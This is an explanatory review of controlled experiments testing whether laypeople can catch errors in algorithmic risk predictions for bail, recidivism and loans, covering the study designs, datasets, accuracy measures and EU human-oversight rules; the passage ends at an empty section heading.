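# Can laypeople tell when a risk prediction is wrong? Evidence from controlled experiments

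## What do these experiments ask people to do, and why?

A risk assessment, or risk tool, is a statistical model that estimates the probability of a bad outcome, such as a new arrest or an unpaid loan. It finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to a new one. The user sees the result as a percentage, a score or a label such as "high risk". American courts use these tools at bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and at sentencing and parole. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes judges, correctional authorities and parole boards routinely consulting risk tools when they decide on incarceration, supervision and release. Banks use the tools to manage credit risk.

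In these settings, a person makes the decision with information from the tool. One reason is that the decision involves more than risk. Green and Chen (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that a judge at a bail hearing has to weigh the chance of a new arrest against the defendant's liberty and the damage jail does to a family or a legal defence. A public lender has to weigh the chance of default against the aim of helping people whom banks turn away. The other reason is that predictions can be wrong. A model that uses five facts about a defendant cannot account for a sixth, however important, so policymakers count on the person to notice a bad prediction and override it. American courts have relied on a similar division of labour, most prominently in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where Wisconsin's Supreme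 Court allowed a risk score at sentencing but barred judges from letting it determine the sentence.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems to supply them in a form that lets human overseers detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output) and disregard or reverse the system's recommendations, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product legislation. Public authorities that already use a high-risk system have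 until 2 August 2030.

Human oversight of algorithms assumes that people can tell a good prediction from a bad one. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, warn of an "empty cycle of oversight" in which institutions bring in an algorithm because human judgment is unreliable, then ask the same humans to check the algorithm. The experiments test whether ordinary people can do this checking.

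### One session, start to finish

In June 2018, Ben Green and Yiling Chen, both then at Harvard, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked the workers to predict how real felony defendants had behaved after a court released them before trial. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes the full procedure, and they modeled their later experiments on it.

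Workers start with a consent page and a tutorial on pretrial release, then take a multiple-choice comprehension test. They must answer every question correctly to continue. Green and Chen also discarded the data of anyone who needed more than three attempts or failed an attention check, which left 554 of the 601 people who finished. After a short survey about themselves, workers read a brief narrative profile of the first defendant. It gives the defendant's age, race and gender, the type of offence, the number of earlier arrests and convictions, and any earlier failure to appear in court.

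The software randomly assigned 250 of the workers to a control group, which saw only the profile. The other 304 also saw a sentence giving the risk tool's prediction for that defendant, rounded to the nearest 10%. Each worker then estimated, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, how likely the defendant was to be arrested or miss a court date if released. They did this for 25 defendants drawn at random from a pool of 500. An exit survey asked how confident they were in their answers. It also asked those who had seen the tool's predictions how accurate and fair the tool had seemed and how much it had influenced them. Half of the workers finished within 12 minutes.

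Everyone earned $2, plus a bonus of up to eight cents for each prediction. If *p* is the worker's estimate and *o* is the outcome (1 if the defendant broke the terms of release, 0 if not), the bonus was

8 cents × [1 − (*p* − *o*)²].

For a defendant who stayed out of trouble, an estimate of 0% earned the full eight cents, 50% earned six and 100% earned nothing. The squared term is there so that workers earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe. Suppose a worker believes that the true chance is 30%. On average, answering 30% earns 79% of the maximum, while answering 0% earns 70% and answering 50% earns 75%. Green and Chen explained this in the tutorial and included a question about it in the comprehension test, so workers who gave careless or strategic answers knew this would lower their expected bonus. The average bonus was $1.54.

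### Where the cases come from

The profiles describe real people because the researchers need to know how each case ended. Three collections of records supply most of them.

The best-known data come from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, used a public records request to obtain the scores that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had given to 18,610 people in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender. The data are usable but flawed. The reporters found an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400 cases. Charges from outside the county are missing, and the two-year period started at screening, so anyone who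 then spent months in jail had less time to be rearrested.

COMPAS draws on 137 questions, including how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Participants in experiments get much less information. The short Broward profiles that Lin and colleagues used list sex, age, current charge, and earlier adult and juvenile offences.

The second collection is a US Justice Department file on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 of the country's 75 most populous counties. It had no commercial risk score that Green and Chen could use, so they built their own tool with gradient boosted trees, a technique that adds together many small decision trees. They wanted the tool to resemble those used in American courts and did not try to build the best one possible. They followed common practice in withholding race and gender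 from the model, but showed both to participants because a judge would see them too.

The third task involves loans. In March 2019, Green and Chen ran an experiment for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* using anonymised records of 2015 loans, published by the online lender Lending Club. The profiles give the applicant's income, credit score and home ownership, along with the terms of the loan. They leave out race, age and gender, so the loan experiments cannot show whether people treat a prediction differently depending on the applicant's race.

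| Case file | Cases | Bad outcome | Share with bad outcome | Quality of the tool | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County, 2013–14 | 7,214 people with two years of follow-up | New arrest within two years | 45% | COMPAS: 65% of predictions correct | ProPublica; Lin and colleagues |
| Justice Department, 1990–2009 | 47,141 released defendants | Arrest before trial or missed court date | 30% | AUC 0.66 to 0.67 | Green and Chen |
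| Lending Club, 2015 | 206,913 loans | Default | 26% | AUC 0.71 | Green and Chen |
| Lending Club, home improvement, 2007–18 | 45,218 loans | Default | Under 20% | AUC 0.69 | Green and Chen |

Researchers cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that the lender refused. Green and Chen therefore dropped every detained defendant, which is largely why the number of Justice Department cases falls from 151,461 to 47,141. The Lending Club file likewise holds only loans that the company issued. As a result, the people whom judges and lenders considered riskiest are likely to be underrepresented. Participants also see few clear-cut cases. In the 2018 experiment, the tool's predictions ranged from 10% to 60%.

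### How good the tools are

To interpret the last columns of the table, readers need to know the *base rate*, the share of a group that has the bad outcome, because it determines how impressive an accuracy figure is. In the Broward cases that Lin and colleagues used, the base rate was 48% for any new arrest but 11% for an arrest for violent crime. Somebody who predicts that no defendant will be arrested for violent crime is therefore right 89% of the time, and COMPAS did no better on those cases. Predicting that no defendant will be arrested for any crime is right 52% of the time. COMPAS reached 65%, and a simple statistical model using only the facts in the short profiles reached 68%.

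AUC (short for "area under the curve") avoids this difficulty by measuring only whether the tool ranks people in the right order. It is the chance that the tool gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, a tool might predict 50% and 30% for two defendants who were rearrested, and 40% and 10% for two who were not. There are four ways to pair a rearrested defendant with one who was not. The tool orders three of these pairs correctly and one wrongly (30% against 40%), so its AUC is 0.75. Doubling every percentage would not change the AUC, even though the percentages would then be badly off.

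The experimental tools score between 0.66 and 0.71, so they rank roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Green and Chen cite a scale on which 0.66 is "Good" and 0.71 is "Excellent", but the company behind COMPAS used a stricter rule of thumb, quoted by ProPublica, that values between 0.60 and 0.70 suggest "low to moderate" accuracy. This modest accuracy is useful in an experiment on oversight because it is close to that of tools in actual use and gives participants many predictions that did not come true.

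A *false positive* is a person predicted to have the bad outcome who did not have it. In the Broward file, 3,963 people were not rearrested within two years, and COMPAS had rated 1,282 of them as medium or high risk, a false positive rate of 32%. The rate depends on how high a score must be to count as a prediction of the bad outcome. ProPublica counted "medium" as a prediction of rearrest, while Green and Chen used a threshold of 50% for their own tool. ProPublica's best-known finding was that the false positive rate was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, although COMPAS was about equally accurate for both.

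### Two ways of showing the prediction

The 2018 session used the simpler of the two basic designs, in which participants read the profile and the tool's prediction together and answer once. In the other design, they read the profile alone and give an estimate, then see the prediction and answer again. Green and Chen ran both in 2019, calling the first "RA Prediction" and the second "Update".

Each design matches something people do on their own. Of the 156 participants in the 2018 experiment who described how they used the tool, 79 started from its prediction and adjusted it, while 58 formed their own view first and then revised it using the prediction. Ten copied the prediction and nine ignored it.

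The designs differ in what researchers can infer from an answer. Suppose the tool predicts 50% and a participant answers 40%. If the participant answered only once, researchers cannot tell whether the tool pulled the estimate up from 30% or the participant would have said 40% anyway. They have to compare the answer with the average estimate of a control group that saw the same profile without the tool. If the participant had already answered 30% before seeing the prediction, researchers can see that the estimate moved halfway towards it. But this situation is less natural, since a judge who finds a score in the case file has usually not had to write down a number first.

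### Why laypeople, and why a laboratory

In a real courtroom, the judge sees the score along with everything else, so no one can know what that judge would have decided about the same defendant without it. In an experiment, researchers can show the same profile to two randomly formed groups, one with the prediction and one without, so any systematic difference between their answers comes from the prediction. They can also change one feature at a time. Green and Chen's 2019 experiment used the same 300 cases in each setting to compare six conditions, including one that explained the prediction and one that revealed the outcome after every answer.

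These experiments require many judgments. The 2018 experiment collected 13,850, about 14 per defendant in each group, and paid participants roughly $2,000 in total. Researchers can recruit enough online workers at that rate, but not enough judges or loan officers.

Experiments with laypeople can also expose some of a risk tool's flaws before a court or agency adopts it. Green and Chen note that evidence on how professionals use these tools usually comes from systems that have been running for years, by which point a flaw has already affected many people. They add that judges, in other research, show many of the same cognitive and racial biases as laypeople. But crowdworkers are not judges, and Green and Chen concede that online experiments are "no substitute" for studying the tools where officials use them.

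## What counts as an error in a risk prediction, and how is catching one measured?

A risk prediction can be accurate even when the outcome seems to contradict it. Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 40% chance of a new arrest, and police arrest him again within a year of his release. If the tool is accurate, four in ten defendants given that figure will have a new arrest, and he may be one of them. Researchers therefore have to define an error before they can test whether people catch a tool's errors, and not all of their measures use the same definition.

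### Three meanings of "error"

A *missed outcome* is a case that turned out against the prediction, as this one did. Participants cannot identify one by reading a profile, because the profile does not include the outcome. Even a careful reader can only judge how likely each outcome was.

A *forecast error* is a predicted probability that was too high or too low given the information available. If 40% of defendants with a certain record are arrested again and the tool predicts 70% for one of them, the prediction is 30 points too high, whether or not that defendant is arrested again. A participant could catch this error by knowing something relevant that the tool does not use or by weighing the same facts better. The experiments gave participants little chance to do the first. Green and Chen built their loan profiles from exactly the seven facts their tool used, and their defendant profiles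 added only race and gender. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) gave their tool more detail about past offences than participants saw, and wrote that they would not expect participants to beat it. A judge, who hears from lawyers and meets the defendant, may know more than the participants did. Poor error detection in these experiments is therefore stronger evidence about how well people weigh facts they share with the tool than about how well they use facts it lacks.

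"Error" can also mean a fault in the model that pushes its predictions too high or too low for a whole group. Finding one requires outcomes for thousands of people. When Fogliato and colleagues trained models on sentencing records from Pennsylvania, every version without race overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to black offenders, so they included race. They then predicted rearrest from the tool's score alone, and again from the score and race together. If adding race improves the prediction, the same score means a different risk for each group. The model they chose passed this test and a second one that compared the groups within bands of ten percentage points. A participant who reads a few dozen profiles and never learns the outcomes cannot run either test, although someone who already knew about the fault could correct for it.

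Whether a difference between groups counts as an error depends on the standard of fairness used. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use "errors" to cover both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and argue that detecting unfairness requires choosing such a standard. For example, a given score from the Pennsylvania tool meant the same risk for black and white offenders, but the false positive rate was around 35% for black offenders and 13% for white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues expected this gap because the groups' rearrest rates differed. Arrest records may also be misleading. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests without bias and still be wrong about who offends, and comparing its predictions with arrest records would not reveal the error.

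### Scoring a prediction

Researchers know what each defendant did but not what his risk was, so they cannot observe forecast errors in individual cases. They score predictions against outcomes instead. The *prediction score* is the formula behind the bonus payments in Green and Chen's experiments:

prediction score = 1 − (*p* − *o*)²

As in the bonus formula, *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. A perfect score is 1.

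Suppose for a moment that the true risk is known, and call it *q*. Averaged over many such cases, the score comes to

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is the squared forecast error. The middle term comes from chance and lowers the score even of someone who knows the exact risk. It is largest when the risk is 50% and is zero when the outcome is certain.

Suppose a defendant's true risk is 40%. A person estimates 60% without the tool, then revises the estimate to 50% after seeing the tool's prediction of 40%.

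| Prediction | Score if there is a new arrest (4 cases in 10) | Score if there is none (6 cases in 10) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone: 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Tool: 40% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Final answer: 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The tool's forecast is exactly right, but chance still lowers its average score by 0.24, to 0.76, the highest average any forecast could reach. The person's forecast is 20 points too high, which lowers the average by a further 0.04. Because of chance, the tool scores worse than the person in four cases out of ten, although the person misjudged the risk. Scoring more cases makes this less likely, but slowly. In sessions of 40 cases like this one, the person working alone would still outscore the tool about 7% of the time.

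Nobody can determine *q* for a real defendant. Researchers can check whether a tool is *calibrated*, meaning that about 60% of the people it gives a 60% risk have the bad outcome. But calibration is a property of groups. Fogliato and colleagues warned their participants that a tool giving every offender a 42% risk would be perfectly calibrated, because 42% of the offenders were arrested again. Such a tool would be far off for many individuals, but its overestimates and underestimates would cancel out.

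### Measuring how far the tool moved someone

*Influence* is the share of the gap between a person's unaided estimate and the tool's that the person closes after seeing the tool:

influence = (final estimate − unaided estimate) / (tool's estimate − unaided estimate)

In the example, influence is (50 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.5. Influence is 0 if a person ignores the tool and 1 if they copy it. It is below 0 if they move away from the tool's prediction and above 1 if they move past it. Psychologists who study advice call this *weight of advice*. When participants answer only once, the control group's average for that case serves as the unaided estimate.

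The formula becomes unstable when the two starting estimates nearly agree. Suppose the person first says 41%, the tool predicts 40%, and the person settles on 45% after rereading the profile. The influence is 4 / −1, or −4. In an average, that one answer would cancel out eight answers with an influence of 0.5. If the estimates are identical, the formula divides by zero. Green and Chen therefore drop cases with a gap of less than five percentage points, and Fogliato and colleagues drop gaps of five points or less. This makes the averages stable, but influence then describes only disagreements and leaves out cases where the person and the tool make the same forecast error.

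Because influence also does not measure how much the answers improved, Green and Chen measure this separately as *gain*, the share of the gap between the unaided score and the tool's score that people close with the tool's help. In the example, the gain is (0.75 − 0.72) / (0.76 − 0.72), or 0.75. Moving halfway towards the tool closed three quarters of the gap because the score squares the error, so large errors lower it disproportionately.

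### Do people rely on the tool at the right moments?

An overseer who moves halfway towards every prediction, good or bad, has not caught anything. Reliance is *calibrated* if it is higher when the tool's predictions are better. To test for this, Green and Chen take the tool's influence on each answer and the tool's prediction score in that case, and fit a straight line through all the pairs:

influence = *a* + *b* × (tool's prediction score)

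If the slope *b* is positive, participants relied on the tool more in the cases where it did better. If *b* is zero, their reliance was unrelated to how well the tool did, and if it is negative, they relied on it more where it did worse. Green and Chen found a positive slope in only one of ten combinations of task and display.

In the worked example, the tool's score is 0.84 or 0.64 depending on an outcome that no one could foresee, and the participant has to answer before the outcome is known. This chance variation weakens the test because it flattens a real slope, so participants with some ability to spot bad forecasts can appear to have none. It does not create a slope where there is none.

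The score also depends on how risky the case is. A perfect forecast of 50% averages 0.75, while a forecast of 10% for somebody whose true risk is 25% averages 0.79, although it is 15 points too low. Participants who sensibly trusted the first forecast more than the second would push the slope down. A flat or negative slope therefore shows that participants did not rely more on the tool when its measured success was higher, which is what a court would notice, but it does not prove that people cannot recognise a forecast error. Researchers can test that more directly by altering the tool's forecasts, because they then know the size of the error they added.

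### Counting yes and no

Many experiments on AI advice ask people for a yes or no instead of a percentage, and count how often their answers match the tool's. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the usual definitions, in which accepting an incorrect recommendation is overreliance and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. Simple counts like these also attribute to the tool mistakes that people would have made without it. Switching rates avoid this by comparing people's first and final answers. One such rate is the share of cases in which people who started out wrong switched to the tool's correct answer. Another is the share in which people who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice.

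Both kinds of count still depend on the outcome, which people don't know when they decide. If the predictions in the worked example are converted to yes-or-no answers at a 50% cutoff, the person alone predicts a new arrest and the tool predicts none. Switching to the tool's answer is the better choice, since it is right six times in ten. In the other four cases, switching is counted as overreliance, and someone who kept their original answer, which was less likely to be right, gets credit for resisting bad advice.

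Overreliance rates also mix the ability to recognise errors with a general readiness to object. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates the two. Langer and colleagues propose applying it to human oversight. *Sensitivity* is how well people can detect errors, and *response bias* is their tendency to report one given the evidence they perceive. Imagine an overseer who flags 30% of the wrong predictions and 30% of the right ones, and another who flags 60% of each. The second catches twice as many errors but is no better at telling them apart. The usual index of sensitivity is

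*d′* = *z*(share of wrong predictions flagged) − *z*(share of right predictions flagged)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is zero for both of these overseers. Somebody who flagged 50% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the right ones would score 0.84.

A strong bias can sometimes be appropriate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and finds that a neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. A bias towards accepting the advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is. Since risk tools usually outperform the participants in these experiments, some readiness to defer makes sense. Chance still affects signal detection measures, however. If "wrong" means that the prediction did not match the outcome, then nothing distinguishes wrong predictions from right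 ones among defendants with the same record and the same prediction, and even a perfect judge of risk would show little sensitivity.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe a contradiction that arises from grading decisions in hindsight. In many experiments, people with an AI's help do better than people alone but worse than the AI, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet most mistakes in the same data come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. Guo and colleagues instead compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. They define overreliance as following the AI in more of the disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would.

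Guo and colleagues split the payoff that people lose into two parts. Suppose the tool is the better bet in 70 of 100 disagreements. A participant who follows it 70 times, but not in the same 70 disagreements, has the right level of reliance, and all of the loss is *discrimination loss*. A participant who follows it 90 times, in those 70 and in the 20 others where doing so lowers the payoff least, has only *reliance loss*. Separating the two can change the explanation for why people lose payoff. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions, they found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this lowered their payoff very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

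The method has limits when applied to risk predictions. It assumes that people choose either their own answer or the tool's, so it does not naturally accommodate the 50% in the worked example, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The ideal decision-maker is also hard to estimate. When almost every case in the data is unique, matching each one to its recorded outcome gives the ideal decision-maker foresight that no human could have. Guo and colleagues treat that calculation as an upper bound, and they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases.

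### One experiment, several conclusions

Fogliato and colleagues designed their experiment to test how much such choices matter. They took their cases from the records of 117,464 people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts, and counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within three years of release or of starting community supervision. Their tool had an AUC of 0.70 and was right in 66% of cases with a 50% cutoff.

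Of the 1,438 Mechanical Turk workers who tried the survey, about 900 failed an attention check, and 531 supplied usable data. Each judged 40 offenders, estimating the chance of a new arrest on a slider from 0% to 100% and answering yes or no to whether the offender had been arrested again. For the first 14 offenders, participants had no tool but learned the outcome after each answer. For the next 25, they saw the tool's percentage but not the outcomes. In these 25 cases, 260 participants saw the profile and the prediction together, while the other 271 answered both questions from the profile alone, then saw the prediction and could revise their answers. The last case was a final check. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $5, based on their percentages in about half of the 25 cases with the tool and on their yes-or-no answers in the rest. Altogether they gave 28,015 pairs of answers.

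To maximise the bonus, participants should say "yes" whenever their estimate is above 50% and "no" whenever it is below. Only 172 of the 531 always did so. Participants predicted a new arrest in 26% of the cases where they had put the risk below 50%, and most did not keep to any other fixed threshold either. Researchers therefore cannot work out yes-or-no answers from percentage estimates, or the reverse. The analysis in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* had depended on converting percentages to yes-or-no answers at 50%.

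| What the researchers measured | Using percentages | Using yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Movement after seeing the tool | Average distance from the tool fell from 18.8 to 13.3 points; influence 0.37 | 10.2% of answers changed; agreement with the tool rose from 61.7% to 65.4% |
| Improvement after seeing the tool | AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.63 | Accuracy 56.7% before and 57.6% after, not a significant change |
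| False positive rate with the tool | 40.8%, after converting at 50% | 49.2% |
| Share of actual rearrests that participants missed | 40.4%, after converting at 50% | 32.0% |
| Answering first, compared with seeing the tool at once | 13.3 points from the tool, against 16.1 | Disagreed with the tool in 34.6% of cases either way |

The tool's apparent effect depended on the type of answer collected. It substantially changed participants' percentage estimates and made participants somewhat better at ranking offenders, but it had little effect on their yes-or-no answers. Part of the difference may be because participants saw only the tool's percentage, and Fogliato and colleagues derived its "yes" or "no" afterwards. When this implied answer differed from a participant's first answer, the participant switched to it in half of the cases if it was "yes", but in only 15% if it was "no".

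Participants who saw the tool's prediction before making their own gave final estimates further from it than those who saw it afterwards. This was unexpected, because anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to be drawn towards a number they have already seen, should have brought them closer. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that participants who had already given their own answer felt free to accept the tool's, while the others wanted to show that they were not just copying. Accuracy was almost identical in the two groups, at 57.4% and 57.6%, so the researchers concluded that the order made no difference to performance.

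Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a modest benefit from answering first when they compared each group's performance with what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved in that group. Raw accuracy showed no difference. Participants who answered first followed the tool at closer to the right rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

Because of a programming mistake, 188 participants saw all the cases in which the tool's implied answer was correct before any in which it was wrong. They saw no outcomes, and the share who said they trusted the tool was the same at the end as halfway through. This is what one would expect if nothing in a profile shows that the tool got the outcome wrong. Chance complicates the finding that 31% of participants were more accurate than the tool. Even if every participant had an underlying accuracy of 57.5%, the average, about a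 fifth would have scored above the tool's 66% on 25 cases by luck.

Participants spent a median of ten seconds on each offender. The main findings held when Fogliato and colleagues left out the fastest answers, but a ten-second judgment is a poor model of a court hearing. Unlike Green and Chen, Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that the tool influenced estimates more for black offenders than for white ones.

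### Errors in court

A judge's decision can depart from the predicted risk without misjudging the risk. In the Pennsylvania records, courts incarcerated 68% of drug offenders charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although their rearrest rates were 47% and 45% respectively. Under the state's sentencing guidelines, judges are supposed to weigh the gravity of the offence as well as the offender's record.

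*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines errors in real bail decisions from Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received a risk assessment in a random selection of cases. The judge makes an error by demanding cash bail from a person who would have attended court and committed no crime without it, or by waiving cash bail for a person who then misses court or commits a crime. The first kind of error cannot be observed directly, because no one knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. But because cases were assigned at random, the share of people who would have attended court and committed no crime should be the same with and without the assessment. That unknown share cancels out when the researchers subtract the error rate without the assessment from the error rate with it, so they can estimate whether the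 assessment made errors more or less common without knowing how common they were.

That calculation compares hundreds of cases and cannot be used to determine whether a judge relied too heavily on the tool in any one of them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect this to make the EU's rules on human oversight harder to enforce. Proving that an official deferred too much to a system requires establishing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is difficult or impossible for many decisions.

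## How well do laypeople predict reoffending without an algorithm?

Participants usually see the same facts that the risk tool uses, so their predictions without it give some idea of how likely they are to correct its mistakes. It matters which cases they get wrong as well as how many, because someone who is as accurate as the tool but makes the same mistakes will not catch any of them.

### The 2018 comparison with COMPAS

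Julia Dressel was a computer science undergraduate at Dartmouth College when she read about the dispute over ProPublica's findings. She says in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that those involved assumed algorithms predict reoffending better than people, but she could find no research proving it. She and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth, tested this assumption in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018).

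Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from a dataset of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and recruited workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker read 50 short profiles giving the defendant's age, sex, current charge and its severity, and earlier adult and juvenile offences. For each profile, the worker predicted, yes or no, whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, workers learned whether they were right and how accurate they had been so far. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time. Twenty workers judged each defendant. A second group did the same task with the defendant's race added to the profile.

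Workers who did not know the defendant's race were right 62% of the time on average, while COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that this difference is statistically significant. Dressel and Farid also took a majority vote of the 20 workers who judged each defendant, which was right in 67.0% of cases without race in the profile and 66.5% with it. The 67.0% figure is not significantly different from COMPAS's accuracy. The vote made the headlines, but the average for individuals is more relevant to oversight, since a court normally has one judge checking a score.

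In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) reports that individual scores ranged from 38% to 80% and takes this as a warning against relying on any one person. But luck could account for most of the range. If 400 equally skilled people each had a 62% chance of being right on each of 50 cases, the worst would typically score about 42% and the best about 82%.

Leaving race out of the profile did not remove racial differences in the errors. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, found that the pooled answers of workers who did not know the defendant's race wrongly predicted a new crime for 45% of the black defendants who had no new arrest, and for 25% of the white ones. The figures for COMPAS were 39% and 31%. These groups are small, so the exact gaps are uncertain, and ProPublica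 found a wider gap for COMPAS in the full file. In Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Dressel attributes the racial differences to black Americans being more likely to have earlier offences on their record. Adding race to the profile moved the pooled risk scores only slightly, by about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, up for black defendants and down for white ones.

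### Votes are not probabilities

Because courts often see graded scores, Bansak reanalysed the workers' answers as probabilities. If 15 of the 20 workers who judged a defendant answered yes, he treated this as a predicted 75% chance of reoffending. He compared these percentages with the predictions of two statistical models that used the same seven facts.

Too many of the workers' percentages were close to 0% or 100%. Their average squared error was 0.240, which corresponds to a prediction score of 0.760. Answering 50% for every defendant would have scored 0.75. Both models scored significantly higher than the workers. The pooled answers were much better at ranking defendants, with an AUC of 0.71. The models ranked defendants better still, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on how Bansak modelled the uncertainty.

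Adding up votes can make a group look overconfident when none of its members is. If all 20 workers think a defendant's risk is 60%, all 20 answer yes, and the pooled prediction is 100%. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never presented the share of votes as a probability. His analysis is a good reason not to replace a risk tool with a vote, but it cannot show how well one person estimates a risk.

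### The replication and three more datasets

Lin and colleagues asked individuals for percentages directly. Each of 645 Mechanical Turk workers judged 50 people on a scale that left out 50%, so that the researchers could convert every answer to yes or no. Workers received a bonus based on their prediction score. Some workers, chosen at random, learned the outcome after each answer. To allow for learning, the researchers scored only the last ten answers from these workers.

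Two of the four experiments used the same 1,000 Broward defendants as the original study. Workers predicted any new arrest in one experiment and an arrest for violent crime in the other.

| Share of predictions that were right | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | Arrest for violent crime (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Workers with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
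| Lin and colleagues' own model | 68% | 89% |
| Answering "no" every time | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces the 2018 result. In the second column, workers did far worse than COMPAS, although they were told repeatedly in the instructions how rare violent rearrests were. Without feedback, they were wrong in 40 cases out of 100. Only 11 defendants in 100 had a violent rearrest, so at least 29 of those 40 mistakes must have been false positives. Feedback made workers less inclined to predict an arrest, but they still did worse than they would have by answering "no" every time.

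Unlike these figures, rankings do not depend on converting percentages to yes-or-no answers. Lin and colleagues compared rankings in two further datasets, covering 311 people under correctional supervision in a midwestern state and 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern one. In the first group, 29% were arrested again, and in the second, 9% returned to prison or jail. Both states used the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), another common risk tool.

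Some workers saw a short profile with age, gender and number of past arrests. Others saw an enriched profile that added a sentence on each of ten LSI-R factors, such as employment and drug use. With short profiles, workers ranked people about as well as a statistical model that used the same facts. With enriched profiles, the model improved but the workers barely did. Suppose the southwestern state could closely supervise only half of its probationers. Choosing the half that workers with enriched profiles considered riskiest would include 58% of those who later returned to custody, compared with 50% for a random half. Using the LSI-R would include 74%, and using Lin and colleagues' model would include 80%. The differences were smaller in the midwestern data, where the figures were 57% for workers, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model.

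### Why laypeople kept up in the original task

The studies found similar results on the original task but reached different conclusions about how closely it resembles a court's. The task's base rate near one half, short profiles and constant feedback helped people match the tool's accuracy.

Overestimating risk lowers accuracy only slightly when the base rate is near one half. A person who predicted a new arrest for every defendant would be right 48% of the time in the original task, but only 11% of the time for violent crime. This difference in base rates explains much of the gap between the two columns of the table. That part of the gap would appear even if people were equally good in both tasks at telling the riskier defendants from the others.

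The short profile includes facts that predict reoffending and leaves out the rest, a selection that is normally part of what a risk tool does. Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom have spent much of their careers on risk tools, argue that this gave laypeople an "edge", because a real case file is full of irrelevant and misleading material. Lin and colleagues' results support the narrower conclusion that people gain little from extra facts that a model can use. Their enriched profiles did not make people less accurate, but every added fact was relevant to risk, so the experiment did not test whether irrelevant facts distract people.

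Feedback mattered less to the original result than the debate suggests. Without feedback, people's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for violent crime but by only two for any new arrest. Sharad Goel, one of Lin's co-authors, says in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* that performance "dropped dramatically" without feedback, which is true only for violent crime. Farid defends the feedback as a substitute for the years of experience that judges and probation officers have. But people learn to predict from experience only if they find out how their cases turned out, and judges often never do.

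Even with a moderate base rate and some feedback, participants in Fogliato and colleagues' study gave unaided answers that were right slightly less often than if they had always answered "no".

### Shared facts and shared mistakes

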